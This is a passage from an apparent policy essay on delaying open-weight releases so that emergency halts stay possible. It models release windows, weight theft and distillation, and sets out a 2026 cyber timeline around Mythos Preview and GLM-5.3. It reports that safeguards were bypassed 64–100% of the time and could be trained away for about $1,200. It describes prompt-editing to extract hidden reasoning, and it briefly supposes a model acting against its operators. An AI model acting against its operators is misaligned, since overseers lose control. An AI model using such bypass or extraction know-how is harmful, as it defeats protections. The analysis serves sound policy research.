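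Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger telling Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic admitted that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. A rule that sets a ceiling therefore has to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. A company might reasonably release a hosted model anyway and monitor it closely. It would not have that option with open weights, so for them an inconclusive result should count as a failure.

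### Thresholds that change when a model reaches them

A company that sets its own ceiling can raise it, and has the strongest reason to do so when a valuable model is about to exceed it. Changing the tests can have the same effect without any change to the ceiling's wording. One recommendation for gpt-oss was that OpenAI drop the test on published laboratory procedures from its criteria, because the test covered real-world problems imperfectly. OpenAI rejected the recommendation, saying that dropping the test would leave a major gap. The test was also one of those on which gpt-oss fell clearly short of experts, so without it OpenAI would have had less evidence that the model was below the High threshold.

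Companies also have good reasons to revise their thresholds. Meta said in its *Frontier AI Framework*, which preceded its current policy, that it expected to make changes as the technology and its own understanding developed. The current policy lets Meta add outcomes or remove ones that no longer meet its criteria. Meta argues that catastrophic outcomes are a steadier basis for thresholds than particular abilities, which change with every generation of models. This is sensible, but it doesn't stop a company from revising its thresholds for convenience. A company could guard against that by judging each model under the rules in force when testing began and requiring outside approval for any change that loosened them.

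### Why training compute is a poor substitute

Measuring the computing power used to train a model is much easier than testing for dangerous abilities, and some laws use it as a threshold. But it would be an unreliable ceiling on capability. For example, OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer to train gpt-oss-20b, yet the larger model scored 62.4% on a test of repairing real software and the smaller one scored 60.7%. The smaller model lagged further behind on questions that require broad scientific knowledge.

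How long a model reasons before it answers can affect its performance more than differences in training. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest, with the same weights. A limit on training compute would not distinguish between these settings, and anyone who downloads the model can choose which one to use.

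Compute is still useful as an early warning, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is nothing to test yet. Meta uses compute this way. A substantial increase in compute can trigger a new preparedness report, and so can crossing a risk threshold, even if the model is small.

### What a ceiling does during a halt

During a halt, a model above the ceiling stays private even without a stop clause. Models below the ceiling can still be released, which is acceptable if the ceiling covers the ability that caused the halt. But if the halted model did something nobody had anticipated, a weaker model awaiting release might be able to do it too, and would pass every test because none of them check for that ability. The developer would then need a stop clause to hold back pending releases while it added the new ability to the ceiling and retested them.

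After an incident, a developer might not be able to run capability tests immediately, because a halt can cover evaluation as well as training, as OpenAI's did in September. In that case, the developer should not rely on results from before the incident, since those tests may have missed the ability that caused it.

The developer could eventually publish a withheld model if it removed the dangerous ability in a way that downloaders could not easily reverse. Özcan and colleagues describe early research on erasing selected knowledge and making weights resist tampering, but they stress how uncertain the results are. The gpt-oss work is also discouraging, because OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as a comparable one trained on the full amount. A repaired model would need to pass the worst-case fine-tuning test again before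 anyone could conclude that the ability was gone.

Better defenses could also make a release acceptable. If laboratories that make DNA to order reliably screened every request, a model's advice on pathogens might no longer enable an attack, and the developer could reconsider withholding the model. For a model that can spread and sustain itself, the equivalent defense would be a proven way to find and stop unauthorized copies on other people's hardware. Until such a defense existed, the weights would have to stay private, and Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might never be released.

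## Whom one developer's restraint holds back

A release rule binds only the developer that adopts it, but the haltable window for a capability closes as soon as anyone publishes weights that have it. If a company waits a year and a rival publishes a comparable model in the fifth month, the last seven months of waiting do nothing for a halt. Someone could also steal the company's weights, or copy the model's abilities through its hosted service. The window therefore lasts at most

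W(x) ≤ min(D, R, C)

where D is the developer's own delay, R is the time until a rival publishes comparable weights, and C is the time until somebody publishes a stolen or copied version. All three run from the day the capability first exists in a closed model.

With D at 12 months, R at 5 and C at 8, the window lasts 5 months. Extending the delay to 24 months would not lengthen the window, while cutting it to 2 would shorten it by 3. A halt order would not reach a stolen copy of the weights, even if the thief keeps it private. Such a theft does not close the window in the sense used here, but anyone planning a halt should count C only up to the theft.

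Nobody knows R and C in advance, and this uncertainty shortens the window further because either event could come early. Suppose rivals take six months on average and thieves or copiers take twelve, and each group's chance of succeeding stays the same from week to week. The combined rate is then three successes a year, two by rivals and one by thieves or copiers, so the first comes after four months on average. A six-month delay therefore gives an average window of 3.1 months, and a twelve-month delay only 3.8.

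### Who finds a substitute first

A delay also affects some people more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a laboratory that already has an AI system useful for both attack and defense. If the laboratory withholds it, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute. Opportunistic adversaries mostly can't, and their number grows as access gets easier. Defenders are the many separate organizations and software maintainers who could use the system to protect themselves and others.

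The laboratory can keep the model on controlled servers, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it immediately with default safeguards, or publish it immediately with minimal restrictions. Commey ranks these four policies by social welfare, which is the benefit of access minus the harm, with later years counting for less. Each policy can also carry a one-time penalty, which for published weights represents the losses that follow because nobody can recall the weights.

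Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, which combines every route, including theft, copying, independent development and a rival's release. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who wait about 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 1.43 years.

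A group that gets a substitute at time T keeps it from then on. If ρ is the yearly discount rate, this access is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years. Averaging over all possible values of T gives

access under restriction = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Under restriction, a group's discounted years of access rise with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Sophisticated adversaries therefore get more access than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86, so restriction reduces adversaries' access by 0.77 years and defenders' by 0.95.

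Commey stresses that this result does not show that the laboratory should publish. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no other way to get the capability, so publication gives them nearly all of it. The comparison also reverses if defenders are faster than sophisticated adversaries. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for sophisticated adversaries, release gives those adversaries about 3.7 times as much added expected capability as it gives defenders after one year.

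An organization that can download a model may still be unable to use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3, which a small hospital is unlikely to have. When Commey adds a delay between publication and effective use to the baseline, immediate release with safeguards beats the defender-first window only if defenders put the weights to use before sophisticated adversaries do.

### The odds of a head start

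Giving defenders the model first helps them only if they finish deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. Commey derives the chance of this from three quantities:

- μ is the rate per year at which the selected defenders complete deployment.
- λ is the rate per year at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute.
- τ is the length of the window in years.

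The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that adversaries still have nothing at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would win the race with no deadline. The factor in parentheses is the chance that either side finishes before the deadline.

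| Case | μ | λ | τ | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow defenders, fast adversaries | 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 0.11 |
| Baseline rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | 6 months | 0.60 |
| Baseline rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 0.70 |
| Baseline rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | No deadline | 0.72 |

In the first case, which is Commey's own example, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. Even an unlimited window would raise their chance of success to only one in nine. At the baseline rates, extending the window from six months to a year adds ten percentage points, and removing the deadline adds two more. After the first year, defenders gain much more from working faster than from having more time.

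### How much the ranking depends on the inputs

Commey compared the four policies by running a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, then repeated the runs with narrower and wider input ranges.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Best policy, reference ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
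| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Immediate release, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Controlled access wins only 7.7% of the time in the narrow ranges and more than four times as often in the wide ones. This difference comes from the choice of input ranges and not from new evidence about the world, so the percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Commey calls the inputs illustrative and lists six quantities that researchers would still have to measure, including how long sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

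The speed of adversaries affects the result less than the level of opportunistic misuse does. Controlled access is the best option in 25.3% of cases when adversary speed is in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 12.9% when it is in the fastest. It is best in 2.5% of cases where opportunistic misuse is lowest and 38.2% where it is highest. The assumed benefits of openness also have a large effect. In the baseline, safeguarded open weights have more than four times the yearly benefit of controlled access, and Commey considers the ordering of these benefits the model's most consequential structural assumption.

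The assumption that matters most for a halt is the penalty for being unable to recall the weights. The baseline sets it at 0.38 for safeguarded release, and the reference ranges stop at 0.65. If everything else stayed the same, a penalty above about 0.73 would put controlled access ahead of immediate safeguarded release. Someone who feared that a model might have to be shut down everywhere could reasonably choose a figure higher than that, so the 43.6% share is weak evidence against withholding such a model.

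### Using the formula for a halt

Extending Commey's head-start formula from defenses to halts can give a rough estimate of the chance that a halt comes in time. In this version, μ is the rate at which people detect a danger and stop the model, λ is the rate at which a comparable copy appears beyond the reach of a halt, and τ is the developer's delay.

If detecting the danger, deciding and carrying out the halt take six months on average, μ is 2. If comparable open weights arrive after four months on average, about as long as they took to follow Claude Mythos Preview in building exploits, λ is 3. A six-month delay then gives

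P = 2/5 × (1 − e^(−2.5)) ≈ 0.37

Extending the delay to a year raises the chance only to 0.40. Halving the time needed for the halt, while keeping the six-month delay, raises it to 0.55.

These figures are too optimistic, because a halt isn't complete until every company running the model has stopped. A software repair protects the hospitals that install it even if half of them don't, but a dangerous capability stays in use if only half of the companies running the model stop. If five companies each take two months on average to stop, independently and at constant rates, the last takes about 4.6 months on average.

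A constant rate also allows the whole halt to finish on the first day, even though its steps happen one after another. If detection, decision and execution each take two months on average, the average total is still six months, but the chance of success with a six-month delay falls from 0.37 to 0.24.

In Commey's model, a defender who finds a substitute reduces harm. But that defender also makes a halt harder, because a copy on their private machines is one more that somebody has to find and stop. For a halt, λ therefore has to cover everyone who might get the model, including people with good intentions.

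The formula also counts a halt on closed copies as a success even if a rival publishes the same capability the next day, which would undo much of the halt's effect. This problem doesn't arise with computer repairs, which last even after attackers get the model.

### Theft of weights

If a restrained developer's weights were stolen, the thief would have a copy of its model. Two known breaches at leading companies did not go that far, according to public accounts. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported that intruders entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its designs from a forum where staff discussed their work. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, reported that outsiders appeared to have gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly. Unauthorized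 use of a hosted model is serious, but the company can still cut it off.

The size of a model's files gives some protection against theft, since an intruder has to move them out of the data center unnoticed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how compression weakens this protection in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. If an intruder could send out 10 gigabytes a day undetected, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 100 days, or ten days if it were compressed to a tenth of its size. These figures are invented, but they show how C can shrink without any change in the developer's release policy. A thief might also accept more loss of quality from compression than paying customers would.

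### Copying through a hosted service

There is much more public evidence of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The most useful outputs are often the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can also distill those models without access to their weights, by opening accounts and sending millions of requests.

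In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Copying can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

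Anthropic later reported larger campaigns. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, over nine times the February total for all three companies. It also attributes 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks, compared with about 150,000 in the February disclosure. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with these companies, but the NSA, CISA and FBI make the same accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the development strategy of six Chinese companies.

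The three US agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was new when Willison discussed its safeguards on 10 June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights about seven weeks later. But Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed models by a wide margin at hacking, so data from a stronger model did not give it all of that model's abilities. Part of the advisory's account is also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the sources for DeepSeek's R1, which came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1.

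How much time distillation saves is disputed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February post, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) between them, enough to improve a model meaningfully. But it calls DeepSeek's share negligible and doubts that distillation was crucial or that anyone could easily convert its effect into months of lag. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse. Large-scale reinforcement learning also requires a developer to generate most of the training material with its own model, which takes computing power that distillation can't replace. The volumes reported in September weaken the point about DeepSeek, but they don't show how many months any company saved.

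Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, shows what can happen when one developer protects its model better than others do. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model. It used the other company's model to solve hacking challenges and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview, which was not available to the general public. Restricting access apparently protected Mythos Preview from copying, but Zhipu still published the weights of a model with a strong ability to build exploits.

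Defenses against distillation have improved since then. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), posted on 12 October, gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. One method stops new accounts from editing the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, a common way to get the model to reveal that reasoning. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic also bans accounts, sometimes within two hours of an attack, and charges for some blocked requests.

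Cutting a copier's data by 99% reduces what it learns by less than 99%. In a test by Anthropic that 许 describes, a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a set of real software repairs, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that small student models could recover most of the difference between learning from summaries and learning from full reasoning. The researchers expanded the summaries into longer reasoning, then trained the students further by trial and reward. They tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) adds that how strong a defense looks depends on how many requests the attacker can send, how much data the attacker already has and what the service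 reveals.

When a developer delays publishing a model's weights to keep a halt possible, hosted access still lets customers and evaluators discover dangers, but it also allows distillation, in which others train their own models on the model's answers. Keeping the model inside the company prevents this kind of copying, but fewer people can then find its dangers. Giving access to selected evaluators and customers, as with Mythos Preview, is a reasonable compromise. If the developer later halts the model, copiers can't collect more answers, but they keep the ones they already have.

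### When one developer's restraint still helps

Under the minimum rule, a developer that leads the open field can lengthen the window by waiting, but only until the next comparable open model appears. If it would have published in month 3 and its nearest rival will publish in month 5, waiting adds two months. Waiting adds nothing only if another developer would have published first anyway, as would happen here if the developer had planned to publish in month 6.

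By the December estimate of how far open models lag, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo. If no other open model came between them, holding back Kimi K3.1 Pro could have lengthened some windows by up to 84 days.

Companies at the closed frontier have even more influence, because the window exists only while they keep their weights private, though doing so doesn't guarantee a long window. If one of them published its best model on the day it finished training, there would be no window, however far its rivals lagged behind.

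Restraint can also slow rivals. Once a strong model is public, other developers can build on its weights and generate unlimited training data from it, and no one can stop them by banning their accounts. Publishing one model can therefore bring forward the next open release and shorten the window for capabilities that neither model has yet. Commey's model assumes that each group's rate stays fixed whatever the others obtain, so it omits this effect and may understate how much a leading developer achieves by waiting.

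A developer has much less influence when a rival has a comparable model. If Moonshot and Z.ai were about to publish comparable models in the same week, they could lengthen the window only if both waited. This is the main argument for a rule that binds them both.

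## Hacking ability in 2026: what happened while open models lagged

For several months in 2026, closed models could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish, but no open-weight model could. The start and end dates of this period are known, so we can check how companies and governments used the time.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It gave access to trusted defenders of critical software through a program called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model generally.

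At first, outsiders had trouble judging how large the advance was. Anthropic said in May that no public test of exploit-building was hard enough for the model. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare it with GPT-5.5, which hid a large gap between the two. Harder tests, including ExploitBench, came out about a month after the announcement. A government that wanted independent measurements before ordering a halt would have had to wait that month for a suitable test.

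Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had trained the model to find flaws, but in the model card, quoted in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it admits that hacking ability grew faster than it expected, most of all in the later stages of an attack. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

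Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so anyone with similar methods and enough computing power could have tried the same thing from then on. If Z.ai had fine-tuned GLM-5.2 for hacking as a worst-case test before publishing it, it might have discovered the hacking ability two months earlier.

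| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| Mid-June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 | About 70 |
| 14 August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 as a hosted model | 129 |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 | 163 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its report on GLM-5.3 | 175 |
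| 17 October | Attackers are already exploiting a flaw in PHP | 193 |
| 21 October | The PHP Foundation's planned date for repairs | 197 |
| 24 November | The UK reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks | 231 |

The window for building exploits lasted 143 days from the announcement, or about five months. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main results from Anthropic's September report. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that required hijacking open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic interprets those zeros as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

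Open models lagged about half as long in finding flaws as in exploiting them. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that, within days of GLM-5.2's release in June, testers found it performed in roughly the same range as Claude Mythos at detecting certain kinds of flaw.

The best closed models had also improved by August. In Z.ai's own tests, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 still had a better tool than anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3.

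### How defenders used the months

Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Each needed a repair, which users then had to install. By autumn, repairs were coming quickly. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

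Defenders could also find more flaws by spending more on computing. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had teams of agents search 15 open-source projects. Agents that shared information found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, and used about four times as many tokens.

Anthropic chose which organizations got this head start. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objects that a private company with limited staff was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. If the company missed a flaw in the software of a hospital or power grid, people who had no say in the decision would suffer the consequences. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* adds that the announcement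 gave thieves a much stronger reason to steal Anthropic's weights.

Government testers made little use of the window. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the date it gives for the model's release. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came 20 days after the weights were released. Of the three strong open models that appeared that summer, only Kimi K3 had a government assessment published before its weights came out, and the gap was only four days.

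Z.ai used its own two weeks to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards and let selected security partners work with the model in controlled environments. It also announced that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. But the safeguards remained weak. Simple techniques got around them between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, and Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200.

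The rush of repairs also gave attackers an opportunity, because open-source projects often publish a repair before they ship it to users, and the new code shows where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use published repairs to attack six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For every version, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took no more than 48 hours. Attacks on the most recent versions also required a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

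Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them. Both browsers now get weekly updates, but a fix can still be visible for several days before users receive it. During those days, a flaw that defenders have fixed may therefore be more dangerous than one that nobody has noticed.

### Whether anyone called a halt

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview but kept it running. The closest thing to a government halt was a US export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. According to Cyber Security News, the restrictions covered Mythos and Fable, and the government worried that the models could find software flaws by themselves. Once GLM-5.3 was on the market, Baptista and Chen described Mythos as available to vetted organizations, so the withdrawal evidently did not last.

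The directive was meant only to keep the models from foreigners. Cyber Security News points out that GLM-5.2 weakened the case even for that, since it suggested that adversaries could develop comparable hacking abilities without access to American models.

OpenAI's August pause halted only some of its own training. The day before the announcement, the company's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. The pause did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3's weights ten days after OpenAI's announcement.

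In the two weeks before publication, only Z.ai or the Chinese government could have ordered a halt. Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, but mentioned no attempt by any government to block this one. Officials may have privately discussed blocking it. Z.ai published the model even though it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used it.

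### Black October

In the week of 19 October, so many critical flaws became public that people began to speak of "Black October". The most serious were in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several groups used OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over the computer running a website. One had been in the code for 14 years, and someone had noticed it in 2024 but had not considered it significant. Six months of searching with Mythos Preview and its successors had apparently not led anyone to repair it.

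The PHP Foundation planned to keep the details of the flaw secret until it released fixes on 21 October. Dan Lorenc, whose team was helping to test the fixes, had at first heard only that something was coming in PHP. That night, his team found the flaw by asking a frontier model to look for bad vulnerabilities. Lorenc later broke the embargo by shipping the patched software more than six hours early. Amazon reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw as early as 17 October.

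The Internet Archive and several other sites went offline while their staff installed patches. The Archive used Claude to adapt the patches to its older versions of PHP, and used models running on its own machines to simulate attacks. It was back online within a day.

If another team can rediscover a flaw overnight, the people who first found it cannot count on keeping it secret for weeks. After the PHP episode, OpenAI drew up a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. Under the plan, software maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Zorz (2026) reported the plan in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* on 22 October, more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

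On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). Three weeks earlier, officials had said that the surge in newly discovered flaws had not yet brought a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true, because attackers may have been using AI to exploit already known flaws, and AI-assisted attacks can become more common without the total rising as fast.

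### How much of the harm came from open weights

The PHP crisis is weak evidence against open weights, because the researchers who found the flaws used a closed model and the attackers could have used any model or none.

The NCSC's report links the attacks to open models more directly. It attributes them largely to widely available hacking frameworks, which let AI agents run security tools, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorized access to hosted models. The report groups open models with resellers, so its explanation doesn't show how much of the rise came from each. It also says that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools didn't let attackers do anything they couldn't have done otherwise. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

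This makes it unlikely that GLM-5.3's most worrying ability, building sophisticated exploits, drove the rise. The window for that ability closed on 28 August, just before the attacks increased, but attackers who use old flaws don't need it. Less capable models were already good enough for many attacks. Johnson reports that in August the security company XBOW found strong hacking performance in a "middle class" of models that included the open GLM-5.2 and closed models from xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Six months earlier, models of this class had struggled with moderately complex tasks. By August, they were cheap enough that a user could run them many times on the same problem and sometimes beat a more expensive frontier model.

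If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private until 2027, most of the attacks that the NCSC describes would probably still have been possible. Open-weight models as a whole did contribute to the attacks because they lowered the price, and some attackers might have given up if they could only use resold access. Shutting down a hosted model would cut off every reseller at once, but attackers could keep using any open models they had already downloaded.

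### The dispute over GLM-5.3

On 6 October (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". By then, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little evidence that much had changed. He expected an open Mythos to lead to more security incidents, but saw this as an acceleration of existing trends.

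Lambert (2026) reconsidered this claim on 30 October, after the PHP crisis, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert largely stands by it but is now nervous about it, and concedes "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also gives more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. Some warnings still seem exaggerated to Lambert, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. Public infrastructure had not gone down, and an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use GLM-5.3's Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the web page.

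The mild consequences of GLM-5.3's release are poor evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for 143 days. In April, attackers would have had it on the first day, before anyone had repaired the flaws that Glasswing went on to find. Lambert's first post was also early, appearing 39 days after GLM-5.3's weights and 11 days before the first known attacks on PHP.

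Fasano and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too. The techniques that got around those safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Stronger safeguards would mainly have raised the cost of misuse above $1,200, since anyone who downloaded the model could still have removed them through further training.

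In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited Kimi K3's weak results on ExploitBench to suggest that open models might be less dangerous than feared. Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 the next month made that view outdated.

Some arguments for open models do not depend on the threat being small. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favors caution. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells processors that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

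The July break-in at Hugging Face provides the most concrete example in favor of openness. When the company investigated, the guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests as hacking, so it used the open model GLM-5.2. Stricter safeguards on closed models can leave a defender dependent on open ones in an emergency. Ament and colleagues, who showed how useful GLM-5.3 is to attackers, make no claim about whether open models favor attackers or defenders overall.

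### Why this was not a test of an emergency halt

In April, Anthropic could have shut Mythos Preview down on its own servers, but defenders would have lost their best tool and rivals would have kept working toward the same ability. Because the danger came from misuse, it made sense to keep the model running and limit who could use it.

When a model acts against its operators, the danger comes from continuing to run it, and giving it to trusted partners puts it on more tasks and in more networks. Defenders could not safely have used such a model to prepare. A halt would have had to stop it, along with any similar models at other companies, before anyone published comparable weights. The 143 days are a realistic value for W(x), but nobody attempted such a halt in 2026, so they don't measure how long several companies would take to agree on one and carry it out.

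On the open side, too, release rules had little effect on the length of the window. For the first 129 days, Z.ai had not launched a model with the ability. Only the last 14 days, about a tenth of the total, came from its decision to wait. If Z.ai had caught up in the middle of May and then waited the same two weeks, the window would have lasted less than two months.

Open models may already be lagging behind another advance in hacking ability. On 1 December, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking simulation AISI had built, which had no planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If both models are closed and open ones trail by the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in July, weights with this ability will be available for download between about April and July 2027.

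## Rules that would bind every developer

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3's weights, and a rival with a similar model could have decided not to wait. A law or an international agreement could set one rule for everyone. It would have to define which models must stay private, give someone the time and access to test each model before publication, and apply to every developer able to build a comparable model.

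Reaching every developer is the hardest part, because the first release anywhere ends the window. Raschka's December estimate put China's leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo. If no other open model came close, an American law that held back Ergo would not lengthen the window, because Kimi K3.1 Pro would already have closed it. A Chinese law that held back Kimi K3.1 Pro would add at most 84 days. For a longer window, both countries would need to act.

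A release rule is easier to police than a limit on training, because everyone can see when a developer publishes weights. But nobody can undo a breach once the weights are public, so a rule for all developers must require advance notice. For example, it could set a minimum period in which testers have the final weights and the public can use the model only through the developer's servers.

### The European Union

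The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts general-purpose models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Developers of free and open-source models trained with less than 10^25 operations are exempt from most of the documentation the Act requires of others. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and the exemption no longer applies. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, whether it sells access or gives the weights away.

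A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses at once, times the number of tokens it trains on. A model that uses 42 billion parameters at a time, like Meta's Muse Spark Open, would reach the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (42 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

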